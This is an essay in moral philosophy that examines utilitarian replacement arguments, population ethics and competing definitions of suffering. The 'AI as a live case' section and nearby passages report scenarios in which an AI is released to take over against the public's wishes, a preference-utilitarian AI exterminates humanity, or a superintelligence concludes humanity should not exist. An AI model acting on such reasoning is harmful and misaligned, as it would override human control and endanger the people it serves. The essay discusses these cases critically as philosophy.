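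Another option is to give extra weight to what already exists. Conservatives about value, in the philosopher G. A. Cohen's sense, think we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with a better one. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog by a utilitarian who accepts replacement, argues that this view fails however we count the loss. If replacing someone carries a single penalty of 1,000 units, a parent should still exchange her child for another who would be more than 1,000 units happier. In the table, a penalty of 60 would save the present population, but not if the replacement population were worth 200. The penalty could instead grow with how long the original would have lasted, but the post claims that this version also has counterexamples. To rule out replacement altogether, a conservative would need a penalty that no gain could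 exceed, and would then no longer be simply adding up well-being.

Some utilitarians accept the conclusion. A participant in the discussion that Ngo began argued that only experience matters and personal identity does not, and asked what would be bad about someone vaporising you in your sleep if a perfect copy appeared a millisecond later. But the copy would have your memories, your friends and your half-finished work. A happier stranger would have none of these, so a person could accept the copy and still object to the stranger. Like Pearce, the participant also distrusted intuitions about particular cases because of their evolutionary origins. Intuitions about identity do have such origins, but the conviction that pleasure is good presumably does too.

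### The utility monster

Replacement begins with a killing, but maximising happiness can have a similar result without one. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the political philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more happiness from whatever it takes than others lose by giving it up.

Suppose there are 1,000 loaves of bread, each of which gives an ordinary person 1 unit of happiness. Sharing them out produces 1,000 units. The monster gets 100 units from every loaf, so feeding it all of them produces 100,000. Even if the people's hunger subtracts 10,000 units, the total is 90,000, so a classical utilitarian should feed the monster. Utilitarians normally favour sharing because a loaf does more good to a hungry person than to a full one, but this reason doesn't apply here because the monster never gets full.

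The monster could also be a very large population that turned bread into happiness more efficiently than humans do. Such a population would have the same claim on the loaves, even if no single creature could enjoy itself so much.

### The experience machine

Nozick's other well-known case, from the same book, concerns what happiness is. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes in her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and someone in a tank achieves neither.

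J. J. C. Smart had described something similar a year earlier. He cited an experiment by the psychologists Olds and Milner, who put electrodes into rats' brains and found that some rats would neglect food to keep pressing a lever that stimulated their brains. Smart imagined a future in which people work a few hours a week and spend the rest of their time at a switch, giving themselves the pleasures of food, drink and sex. He thought a pure hedonist would have to call this the perfect society if there were no ill effects.

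Smart did not want that society himself, and he tried to explain why. We would be perfectly contented once we became electrode operators, but we are not contented now with the prospect of becoming them. He also held that calling someone happy partly expresses approval of their state, so we hesitate to call an electrode operator happy. Smart saw that this explains our reluctance but does not justify it. He thought that two utilitarians who disagreed about the electrode operator might simply have different ultimate attitudes.

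Bentham's Bulldog, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, calls the experience machine simply an objection to hedonism, the view that well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. That seems right, because a utilitarian who thinks friendship or knowledge is good for people can refuse to plug anyone in while maximising total well-being. But her view could still favour replacing us with a population that has more friendship and knowledge.

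### The cheapest bliss

If only happiness counts, and matter and energy are limited, the best use of them is whatever produces the most happiness from a given amount. Suppose a human being produces 1 unit of happiness a day and a device that runs on the same energy produces 1,000. Keeping a human alive instead of running a device then means 999 fewer units a day, and keeping a forest or library that takes up the same energy also lowers the total. A strict maximiser would convert them all into devices, and then convert the other planets. Some writers call the resulting material "hedonium".

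The devices might have no thoughts, memories or relationships, since those use energy that could go into pleasure. Someone who shares Mill's preference for higher pleasures would fill the universe with something else, perhaps countless minds enjoying poetry. But human beings are very unlikely to be the most efficient way of producing that either.

J. J. C. Smart discussed an earlier version of this idea, using sheep as his example. If a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, he wrote, then ideally we should use contraception to reduce the human population and keep only enough people to look after millions of placid sheep. He also asked why we should stop at sheep, since fish and beetles might be contented too. He was not worried in practice, because he thought such a replacement could never "become a live issue".

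### Satisfying preferences

Many utilitarians measure well-being by satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. This appears to rule out the tank, since most people want real friends and real achievements. It also gives some weight to each person's wish to go on living.

But some preferences are easy to satisfy, just as some pleasures are easy to produce. *Upgrading moral theories to include complex values*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that an AI built to follow preference utilitarianism would exterminate humanity and create beings whose preferences are easier to satisfy. Suppose a woman has 100 equally strong preferences, of which 70 are satisfied. Subtracting the 30 frustrated ones gives her a score of 40. A creature with 100 equally strong wishes, all for the sun to keep shining, would score 100. It would be easy to make billions of such creatures, and their satisfaction would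 outweigh the frustrated wishes of everyone killed to make way for them. An engineer could also raise the woman's score without killing anyone, by altering her brain so that she wanted whatever was already the case.

She would presumably object to being altered, and a preference utilitarian has to count that objection. But it is only one more frustrated preference, and the new satisfied ones would outnumber it. A utilitarian could remove the reason to create new preferences by holding that satisfying them only avoids frustration and adds nothing good. A world of billions of contented sun-watchers would then be no better than a world with no people. But this negative theory also implies that a child with one unsatisfied wish would have been better left unborn.

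### AI as a live case

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that replacement is now a practical danger. He claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean that way. If AIs can feel, and get more pleasure per watt than humans do, they are real utility monsters, and people who want to maximise total well-being might accept a risk of human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs.

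He allows that perhaps none of these utilitarians would endorse extinction and that many would prefer to keep part of the universe for humans. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose between protecting humans and maximising well-being. If the public voted to keep humans in control of AI, a utilitarian who thought this would prevent an enormous amount of future well-being might be tempted to release an AI that could take over, even with no guarantee that humans would survive.

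The argument about the theory is sound, given what Hendrycks assumes about AI pleasure, but his evidence about people is weaker. He cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that roughly one in ten AI professionals would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better than we are. This is one person's estimate, and someone could hold that view without being a utilitarian. Hendrycks also lists marriages, shared houses and past jobs that connect senior staff at AI companies, especially Anthropic, with effective altruism. These ties are weak evidence of what the staff believe, because people in that movement disagree about utilitarianism.

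Two of Hendrycks's examples seem to omit relevant context. He criticises a paper by Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom for renaming utility monsters "super-beneficiaries" and for describing a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and humans the rest. But in the 2019 discussion, Shulman had rejected feeding existing beings to utility monsters for trivial proportional gains. Hendrycks also quotes Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, as wanting to hand control to AIs. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) supports doing so only "once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested".

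In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader replying to Hendrycks complained that he considers impartiality wrong because he dislikes its conclusions, and that slave owners would have disliked them too. The comparison shows that disliking a conclusion doesn't refute it. But impartiality required slave owners to stop wronging other people, whereas here it requires people to accept their own deaths for the sake of beings who don't yet exist.

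In *Eigenism* (2026), Hendrycks proposes an alternative to impartiality. An agent multiplies each affected person's well-being, w, by that person's connectedness to the agent, c, and the value of an outcome is the sum of c × w. Humans who follow this theory would care more about each other than about distant machines. Bentham's Bulldog objects that it does not rule out replacement. Because the theory gives less weight to anything that has duplicates, it could be right under the theory to kill a happy person with many clones and create someone unique whose life is barely worth living.

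Another reader of Hendrycks's essay pointed out that an AI with the wrong goals would pursue those goals instead of maximising well-being. It might leave a universe with no happiness in it. This gives a classical utilitarian a strong reason to be careful, though it doesn't guarantee that she will be. Suppose that permanent human control is worth 60 units, while releasing an AI now has a one in a thousand chance of producing a million units and otherwise produces nothing. The gamble is worth 1,000 units on average, so she should take it. But if waiting a century would raise the chance to one in two, waiting is worth about 500,000, and she should oppose releasing the AI sooner. Her theory gives her a reason to wait as long as waiting improves the odds, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep humans in control once the odds are good enough.

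## Can a better way of comparing populations avoid it?

Feeding the utility monster and replacing humanity with happier beings both follow from adding up everyone's well-being and preferring the larger sum. Someone could still value well-being but combine the amounts differently. A population axiology is a theory that ranks possible populations from better to worse, and philosophers have developed many, hoping to avoid the worst implications of adding up well-being.

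### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view ranks populations by the sum of their members' well-being. If uᵢ is the lifetime well-being of person i, a population of n people has the value

u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

If 10 billion people have excellent lives, all at level 100, where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, their total is 1 trillion. The total for 200 trillion people at level 0.01 is 2 trillion, so on the total view the second population is better. Any number above 100 trillion would be enough to make it better, and if the lives were even closer to zero, a larger number would be enough.

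The British philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, first published in 1986, Parfit (2004) calls the larger population Z and imagines its members living painless but drab lives, with only muzak and potatoes. He thought this a fairer test than Nozick's monster because anyone can imagine a drab life and then suppose there are very many of them, whereas nobody can imagine a life millions of times better than ours.

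The Earth could never support Z, but Parfit did not think this helped the total view. He compared this defence to that of a negative utilitarian who defends her theory by saying that nobody can destroy all life. By her own theory, she should regret that nobody can. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022) point out in *The Repugnant Conclusion* that the problem arises for any moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal, not only for utilitarianism.

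Gustaf Arrhenius (2011) discusses a harsher implication of the total view, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. Suppose Z has 400 trillion people at 0.01, and add 10 billion people in torment at −100. The drab lives contribute 4 trillion and the tormented ones subtract 1 trillion. The remaining 3 trillion is three times the total of the 10 billion excellent lives, so on the total view, the world that includes the tormented people is better.

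Arrhenius suggests that someone might accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one by giving suffering more weight than happiness. But a fixed weight only raises the number of drab lives needed to outweigh the suffering. If each unit of suffering counted a thousand times, the tormented lives would subtract 1 quadrillion from the total, and a little over 100 quadrillion drab lives would outweigh that.

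### Mere addition

Parfit also reached the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming that the larger total is better. His argument compares three populations, here with illustrative numbers.

| Population | Members | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 100 | 1 trillion |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100 and 10 billion at 50 | 75 | 1.5 trillion |
| B | 20 billion at 80 | 80 | 1.6 trillion |

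A+ contains everyone in A and another 10 billion people, who live across an ocean that nobody has crossed. Their lives are less good but well worth living, their existence harms nobody, and the inequality is nobody's fault. Parfit asked why anyone would think them "such a blot on the Universe" that they should never have existed. If there is no good answer, A+ is not worse than A.

B has as many people as A+, but the worse-off half gain 30 each, the better-off half lose 20 each, and everyone ends up equal. Anyone who denies that this is an improvement has to care more about a loss to the better-off than about a bigger gain to the worse-off. But if B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, then B can't be worse than A.

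The same reasoning applies to B. Each round doubles the population by adding people at half the previous level, then brings everyone to four-fifths of that previous level. After 42 rounds, everyone is below 0.01. If some populations are incomparable, though, the last could be worse than the first even if no single step makes things worse. Parfit closed this gap with a stronger version in which the people who would have existed anyway also gain a little whenever newcomers are added, so every step is an improvement.

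Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, reports that Parfit later doubted whether adding people is harmless when their lives are only just worth living. This doubt does not help much, because by the time the added people's lives are that poor, everybody else's are nearly as poor. In the essay itself, Parfit tried the view that no amount of muzak can make up for the loss of Mozart, though it seemed to him "at times, crazy".

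### Averages

The average view divides the total by the number of people:

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Averaging scores A at 100 and Z at 0.01, so it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. It also blocks the first step in the chain, from A to A+, because A+ has a lower average. A crude version, which counts only those alive at a given time, implies that things would go better if everyone except the best-off died. Parfit avoids this by averaging over whole lives, so that cutting short a life worth living lowers the average.

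The average view runs into trouble when new people are added. Suppose 10 billion people live at level 100, and someone must add either a million people in torment at −1,000 or 10 billion people with good lives at 80. Adding the tormented people would lower the average to 99.89, while adding the happy ones would lower it to 90, so on the average view it is better to add the tormented people. This is an example of what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion, that it can be better to add people with bad lives than people with good ones. And if everyone already lived in torment, creating millions more people whose torment was very slightly milder would count as an improvement, because it would raise the average.

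The average view doesn't even avoid repugnant choices between good lives. Spears and Budolfson (2021) argue in *Repugnant conclusions* that philosophers have overlooked this because they usually compare whole populations, whereas any real choice leaves some people unaffected, including at least those who have already died. Suppose a trillion people in the past lived miserably, at a wellbeing level of −10, and we can now add either 10 billion people at 100 or a trillion at 0.01. Adding the excellent lives would raise the average to about −8.9, while adding the drab ones would raise it to about −5. The average view therefore favours the drab lives, while the total view favours the excellent ones because they add a hundred times as much wellbeing.

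Other theorists have tried to combine the two views. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng multiplies the average by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly:

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹, with k between 0 and 1

Each extra person raises f(n) substantially when the population is small, but f(n) can never exceed 1/(1 − k), so numbers alone cannot make up for a very low average. But Arrhenius shows that the Sadistic Conclusion returns. If k is 0.9 and the population starts with one person at level 100, adding two people at level 1 gives a value of about 92, while adding one person at level −1 gives about 94.

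### Critical levels

Another proposal keeps the sum but raises the standard that a life must meet before it counts as an improvement. If c is this critical level, a population has the value

(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

With c at 10, each life in Z counts for −9.99, so Z comes out as extremely bad, but so do many populations whose members have lives worth living. Adding 10 million people at level 8 subtracts 20 million from the total, whereas adding 100,000 people with bad lives at −50 subtracts only 6 million, so the theory ranks adding the bad lives as better. It also ranks a world in which everyone lives at 8 as worse than one in which nobody ever lived.

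*The Repugnant, the Sadistic, and Two 'Despotic' Conclusions in Population Ethics* argues that the Sadistic Conclusion threatens critical-level views less than it appears to. One reason to think so is that it compares two additions that these views already count as bad, so someone who holds such a view would avoid both if she could. But most people who think a life at welfare level 8 is worth living will not agree that creating it is a loss.

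The choice of c is awkward too. This formula ranks 200 trillion people at 10.01 above 10 billion at 100. A theorist who finds that repugnant can raise c, but with every increase the formula counts more good lives as losses.

### Counting only what is bad

A negative utilitarian gives a population the value

−(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where sᵢ is the suffering in person i's life. Ajantaival (2021), in *Minimalist axiologies and positive lives*, places this in a wider family of "minimalist" views, which define better outcomes solely by the absence or reduction of bad things. Because no life can add anything above zero, no number of drab lives can add up to something great, and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. The Very Repugnant Conclusion doesn't either, since nothing can make up for the torment.

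Negative utilitarianism does not fully escape the conclusion. If each of the 10 billion excellent lives contains an occasional headache, and the drab lives in Z contain no pain, a negative utilitarian still ranks Z higher. She would do so even if Z had only one member, so numbers are not making up for quality, but she still prefers the drab lives to the excellent ones. She also ranks no population above an empty world, which is what the elimination argument relies on.

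### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

So far each theory has avoided one unwelcome result by accepting another. Arrhenius proved that something like this must happen to every theory. He set out five conditions that he thought any acceptable ranking of populations should meet:

1. Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, it is the better population.
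2. General Non-Extreme Priority: there is some number of people for whom having excellent lives instead of barely good ones matters at least as much as making one other person slightly better off.
3. Non-Elitism: it is no worse if one well-off person falls slightly, provided that enough worse-off people rise to the level she falls to.
4. Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with good lives, however many.
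5. Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of barely good lives.

No ranking meets all five. The full proof takes many small steps, but in outline it is a cycle of comparisons. Level 1 is the lowest level of good life, and higher numbers mean better lives.

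1. Begin with a huge population in which everyone is at level 3, a barely good life.
2. Replace most of them with fewer people who have excellent lives. By Weak Quality Addition, with some help from General Non-Extreme Priority, this is at least as good.
3. Raise many of those still at level 3 to excellence and let the rest fall into misery. If enough people rise, General Non-Extreme Priority implies that this is at least as good.
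4. Replace the miserable people with a vast number at level 1. By Weak Non-Sadism, this is at least as good.
5. Bring the excellent lives down to level 2 and raise enough people from level 1 to join them. By Non-Elitism, this is at least as good.

Everyone is now at level 1 or 2, and Arrhenius chooses the numbers so that there are exactly as many people as at the start. Each change was at least as good as leaving things alone, so the final population must be at least as good as the original. But this contradicts Egalitarian Dominance, which implies that the original was better because everyone in it was better off.

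The total view breaks Weak Quality Addition. Average and critical-level views break Weak Non-Sadism. Negative utilitarianism breaks General Non-Extreme Priority, because it puts a slight relief for one sufferer ahead of excellent lives for any number of others. It also breaks Egalitarian Dominance if some painless lives are better than others, because it ranks them all equally. Knutsson does not regard this as a defect. He notes that some people think a satisfactory theory must allow one person's well-being to counterbalance another's ill-being, and he gives Arrhenius's theorems as an example. For someone who rejects that assumption, the theorem is no reason to despair of population ethics.

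Another response is to deny transitivity, the principle that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Arrhenius replies that he can restate the theorem in terms of what people ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The restated theorem describes a situation in which every available act is wrong.

Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, objects that some of the theorems have little more force than the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. If it is vague where lives stop being excellent, the descent may go wrong somewhere even if no step is clearly the mistake. Parfit had denied that his own chain was like this, because each step is supposed to be an improvement, not merely to make no difference. Thomas admits that his own models of a vague theory do not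 look very promising.

At least one of the five conditions, as written, is false. The theorem doesn't establish which one, so someone who is least certain of Weak Quality Addition can reject it and consistently keep the total view.

### Making happy people

All these theories treat creating a person as something that can make the world better or worse. Many people, however, believe in a procreation asymmetry: it is wrong to have a child whose life would be miserable, but nobody has a duty to have a child because its life would be happy. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the second half in 1973, writing that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy ...".

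One reason for this neutrality is the person-affecting view that an outcome can only be worse if it is worse for someone. On this view, leaving a happy child unconceived is not worse, because it is worse for nobody. Vinding writes in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* that, as a classical utilitarian, he had reasoned that if ending a happy life is tragic, so is failing to start one. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and the frustrated wishes and projects it involves, and someone who never exists has none of these.

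The main objection is that neutrality about whether to have a child implies neutrality about which child to have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes a woman with an illness. If she conceives now, her child will have a permanent handicap, and if she waits a few months, she will have a different child without it. Suppose the first child's welfare would be 50 and the second's 80. If having either child is exactly as good as having none, the two choices must be equally good, yet nearly everyone thinks she should wait.

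A defender can answer that "neutral" means incomparable rather than equally good. But Thomas points out that such a view can be neutral about far too much. It can be neutral about creating happy people when this also benefits those who already exist, or even about creating good lives rather than bad ones.

The asymmetry also has an extreme implication. Suppose the next generation will contain 9.9 billion happy people and 100 million miserable ones. If misery counts against creating people and happiness doesn't count in favor, it would be better to have no next generation. Someone could avoid this conclusion by letting the happy lives make up for the miserable ones, but then she would no longer be neutral about creating happy lives.

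### Benatar's asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar accepts this kind of conclusion for every possible child. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues from four claims that coming into existence is always a harm.

| | If the person exists | If the person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad |

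Benatar holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Never existing is therefore better with respect to pain and no worse with respect to pleasure. The argument doesn't depend on how much pain a life contains, so even a century of bliss with one pinprick would be a harm to the person who lived it. Benatar argues separately that people overrate their lives, partly because they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones. His conclusion is about starting lives, and he would have humanity end by people ceasing to have children, not by killing.

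Critics mainly object that Benatar applies two standards in the right-hand column. He judges absent pain impersonally, counting it as good even though it is good for nobody, but he judges absent pleasure by whether anyone misses it. The asymmetry disappears if he applies either standard to both. Under the impersonal standard, the absence of pleasure would be a loss, and if what matters is the effect on someone, neither absence would be good or bad, because there is no one to affect.

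Benatar answers that his four claims explain other things people believe, including the procreation asymmetry, and also explain why nobody grieves for the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island. That is some evidence for the claims, but a person can be unmoved by the empty island and still think that a happy population there would have been better than none. Even if absent pleasure is "not bad", it may be less good than pleasure that someone has, so a very happy life could be worth the pain of a pinprick.

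### Whose conclusions are worse?

Magnus Vinding and Teo Ajantaival accept that suffering-focused views have repugnant implications but think rival views have worse ones. Vinding's *Comparing repugnant conclusions*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, considers two cases. In one, a negative utilitarian must choose between a near-perfect paradise and a small hell. Suppose a trillion people in the paradise live in bliss apart from 0.01 units of suffering each, and a million people in the hell suffer 1,000 units each. The paradise then contains 10 billion units of suffering and the hell 1 billion, so a negative utilitarian who simply adds up suffering must choose the hell.

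Vinding's other case is called "Creating Hell to Please the Blissful". Suppose a trillion people enjoy 100 units of pleasure at every moment of their lives except one, when they enjoy 99. Someone could raise that moment to 100 for all of them by creating a million people in hell, at −1,000 each. A classical utilitarian counts a gain of 1 trillion against a loss of 1 billion and approves. Vinding thinks this case is much worse than the one against his own side, because the blissful people were not suffering and needed no help. He finds the case against his own side unacceptable too, and takes it as a reason to give severe suffering lexical priority over mild suffering.

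In *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* (2022), Ajantaival makes the comparison more systematically, in reply to an earlier paper by Spears and Budolfson. He finds three things that make such conclusions repugnant. First, some people suffer unbearably so that others can have pleasures that relieve nobody's distress. Second, a life "barely worth living" might contain 1,000 units of agony and 1,000.01 of bliss. Third, enough trivial changes can justify something terrible. A classical utilitarian faces all three problems. A negative utilitarian who adds up suffering faces only the third, and one who gives lexical priority to the worst suffering avoids all three. In his tables, every repugnant implication of a minimalist view is also an implication of the corresponding view on which goods can outweigh bads.

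This is persuasive for Vinding's pair of cases. Torturing people to relieve a trillion tiny pains is terrible, but at least it relieves some pain. In his reply to Gustafsson, Vinding cites surveys for the Center for Reducing Suffering in which people gave suffering considerably more weight than happiness. But the surveys don't support the idea that happiness counts for nothing.

Ajantaival's tables are less convincing because they describe the minimalist cases only in terms of suffering, which hides the bliss in the near-perfect paradise. A classical utilitarian who counts that bliss would readily choose the paradise, so only the negative views have this repugnant implication.

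He also excludes the failure to create happy lives, arguing that it is not repugnant at all. To show this, he asks readers to imagine happy people sealed off from everyone else, whose creation nobody will ever know about or remember. This fairly removes the good that people do for one another, and some readers will no longer wish to create such lives. Others will still think it better that the lives exist. Since the two sides disagree about this very point, leaving it out of the count decides much of the result in advance.

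Lexical priority stops a negative utilitarian from choosing the small hell over the paradise, but it doesn't stop them from preferring an empty world to both.

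## What has to reach zero for suffering to have ended?

The formulas in the last section give each person an amount of suffering, sᵢ, but don't specify what that number measures. This rarely matters for reducing suffering, because burns, grief and terror count on any sensible definition, but it matters much more for reaching zero. The nurse on the burns ward has probably heard some patients on morphine say that the pain is still there but they no longer mind it. Those patients are still suffering if suffering means being in pain, but not if it means minding the pain.

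### Six candidates

At least six things might be what a person wants to bring to zero:

1. Sensed pain: the sensation of damage to the body, including where it hurts, how strongly, and whether it is sharp or burning.
2. Felt unpleasantness: how much someone minds an experience, which may be a pain but may also be fear, grief or boredom.
3. Frustrated preferences: wishes that the world does not fulfil, whether or not the person knows it.
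4. Craving for change: a conscious need for one's present experience to be different.
5. Negative self-model moments: moments in which a conscious being undergoes something unpleasant and identifies with it.
6. Extreme suffering: only suffering so bad that the sufferer wants it to stop whatever the cost.

A novelist whose only manuscript burns while she is asleep has a frustrated preference but no unpleasant feeling. Matti Häyry's theory, which counts unmet needs, is close to this third candidate, frustrated preferences. The fourth and fifth candidates come from particular philosophers.

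### Tranquilism

In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) draws on Buddhism and Epicurus to argue that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving for change, and that stronger cravings make the moment worse. A craving can come from thinking about something absent, as when a smoker imagines a cigarette, or from noticing something present, such as a tight shoe.

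Cravings, unlike preferences, are always conscious. A student in dreamless sleep still prefers to finish her degree, but she craves nothing. Gloor also describes someone at work who longs to be at the beach, then forgets about it during an enjoyable conversation with a colleague. He thinks her problem is over even though she is still at work, because only the longing was bad for her.

According to tranquilism, contentment is as good as bliss. Suppose you are half asleep in a warm bed and learn that a one-minute walk through the cold would give you the most intense pleasure of your life, though you would remember none of it afterwards. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed. He extends the reasoning to unconsciousness and non-existence, which contain no cravings either, so tranquilism by itself gives no reason to prefer a contented world to an empty one. But he offers it only as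 an account of the value of experiences, and he allows that people's goals can be a reason not to empty the world.

Severe depression is a difficulty for Gloor's theory, since some depressed people seem too apathetic to want anything changed. Gloor answers that they do feel a need for change and lack only the drive to act on it. Otherwise, he says, we would not call their state bad. That comes close to assuming the theory, because the dispute is about whether a state can be bad without a craving.

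### Metzinger's unit of suffering

*Suffering* (Metzinger, 2016) proposes four conditions that a being must meet to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own. The state must have negative value for it. And the state must be "transparent", meaning that the being experiences it as plain reality and cannot step back from it. When all four hold, the being has a negative self-model moment. A later essay, *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger, 2017), describes a compassionate superintelligence that decides humanity would be better off not existing. It defines a negative self-model moment more briefly, as one in which a conscious system has an unpleasant experience and identifies with it.

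Since each condition is necessary, removing any one of them ends suffering. Metzinger lists six ways to do it:

1. Kill every sentient being painlessly and without warning.
2. End consciousness but leave the bodies alive.
3. Keep consciousness but remove the sense of being a self.
4. Remove all preferences.
5. Let preferences arise, but as events in an organism that nobody experiences as "me".
6. Let identification expand until it attaches to experience as a whole and not to any one subject.

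The last four leave conscious beings in the world, though the people who began the process might not survive it. He also considers a milder form of the first, which would respect existing beings' right to go on living but prevent new ones from coming into existence.

This target leaves out some unpleasant experiences. If a simple animal can hurt without having any model of itself, its pain involves no negative self-model moments. Metzinger prefers caution in such cases and thinks we should give moral consideration to anything with even a rudimentary self-model.

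### Pain that nobody minds

In pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage, people feel pain but are not troubled by it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about thirty, beginning with a patient whom Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in 1928. She could tell sharp from dull all over her body. *Pain suffering and the self* (Gerrans, 2024) quotes their report that she never pulled her arm back with any force when pricked, pinched or struck, and never tried to avoid the investigator. In 1988 Berthier and colleagues reported six more patients. None drew back from painful stimuli or seemed able to learn to protect themselves, and five did not react even to spoken threats.

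Unpleasantness can also occur without sensed pain. Adam Shriver, a philosopher who works on pain in animals, cites a patient with damage to the part of the brain that locates sensations. The patient felt something vaguely unpleasant but could not say where it was or what it was like. So either sensed pain or unpleasantness could reach zero while the other remained.

Researchers disagree about whether people with asymbolia have lost the emotional reaction to pain or the sense that the pain is theirs. Gerrans takes the second account from the philosopher Colin Klein and compares the loss with depersonalisation, quoting someone so detached from a pain that "it feels as if it were somebody else's". If Klein is right, a person might have an unpleasant experience without identifying with it. Metzinger's count would then fall to zero while some unpleasantness remained.

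The clinical evidence is thin. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage in Berthier's patients often spread beyond the insula, the region that many researchers hold responsible, and that nobody had replicated the finding. The patient it describes remained emotionally aware of pain despite extensive damage to the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides of the brain. Pain can still be distinguished from minding it, since patients on morphine make the same distinction, but this case counts against trying to abolish suffering by switching off one of these regions.

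### A woman who feels almost no pain

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish woman who, at 66, had a thumb operation that is normally very painful. Her pain score afterwards was 0 out of 10, and the only painkiller she had on the ward was paracetamol. A year earlier she had needed a hip replacement for severe arthritis that had never hurt. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, and Scotch bonnet chillies gave her only a "pleasant glow".

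The researchers traced this to two inherited changes, a small deletion in a stretch of DNA they named FAAH-OUT and a common variant of the neighbouring gene FAAH. The FAAH enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than the blood of the people they compared her with.

Besides her painlessness, she scored zero on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. If any living person is close to zero on several of the six definitions at once, she probably is. But the questionnaires cover only symptoms of anxiety and depression, and a person with neither can still want things she doesn't have. She also reported losing words in mid-sentence and forgetting where she had put her keys.

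Gerrans reports that other people, who were born insensitive to pain, still become distressed when they look at images of injured bodies. A population without pain could therefore still feel a lot of grief and fear.

### Livestock that don't mind

Shriver (2009), in *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock*, proposes reducing the unpleasantness that farm animals feel. He would prefer people to stop eating factory-farmed meat, but he did not expect them to, since American meat consumption had risen from 190 pounds per person in 1975 to 222 in 2007. He argues that if factory farming is going to continue, we should replace the animals with ones engineered to feel pain without minding it.

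He relied mainly on two experiments with mice. In the first, Feng Wei and colleagues removed two enzymes, AC1 and AC8. The mice still reacted normally to a hot plate, but after an injection of formalin, an irritant, they licked the paw far less than ordinary mice over the next few hours. In the second, Zhou-Feng Chen's group removed a peptide called P311. Those mice had normal sensitivity to heat and pressure but did not learn to avoid the place where they had received formalin. Researchers commonly use this avoidance to test whether an animal minds a pain, since withdrawing a paw may be only a reflex.

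The first change affects only lasting pain, and Shriver admits that both changes might fail in cows or pigs. He also admits that fear, anxiety and depression might remain. The changes would also remove more than pain. Shriver cites studies in which mother mammals stopped responding to the cries of their young after researchers destroyed the mothers' anterior cingulate. He takes this to suggest that the altered cows might be spared the distress of losing their calves, but a cow that no longer minds losing her calf may also no longer care for it.

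*The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983) compared hens that were blind from birth with sighted hens for two months. The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs, ate 44.1 grams less feed a day, kept more of their feathers and seemed less stressed. The philosopher Paul Thompson used this case to pose an ethical problem. As *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* explains it, creating blind chickens or insentient cows would reduce suffering in industrial farming, yet people generally judge it wrong and struggle to say why.

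Later work makes the blind hens a poor example of reduced suffering. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) compared 20 blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks weighed less, walked in circles and pecked at the air, although they seemed calmer when alone. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) reports a follow-up experiment in which nearly 30% of the birds from one blind strain died, compared with 4% of the sighted birds. It suggests that blind hens did well in the early research because the sighted hens were pecking one another so badly. Breeding for blindness probably reduced injuries from pecking but left the birds hungrier and cut off from the flock.

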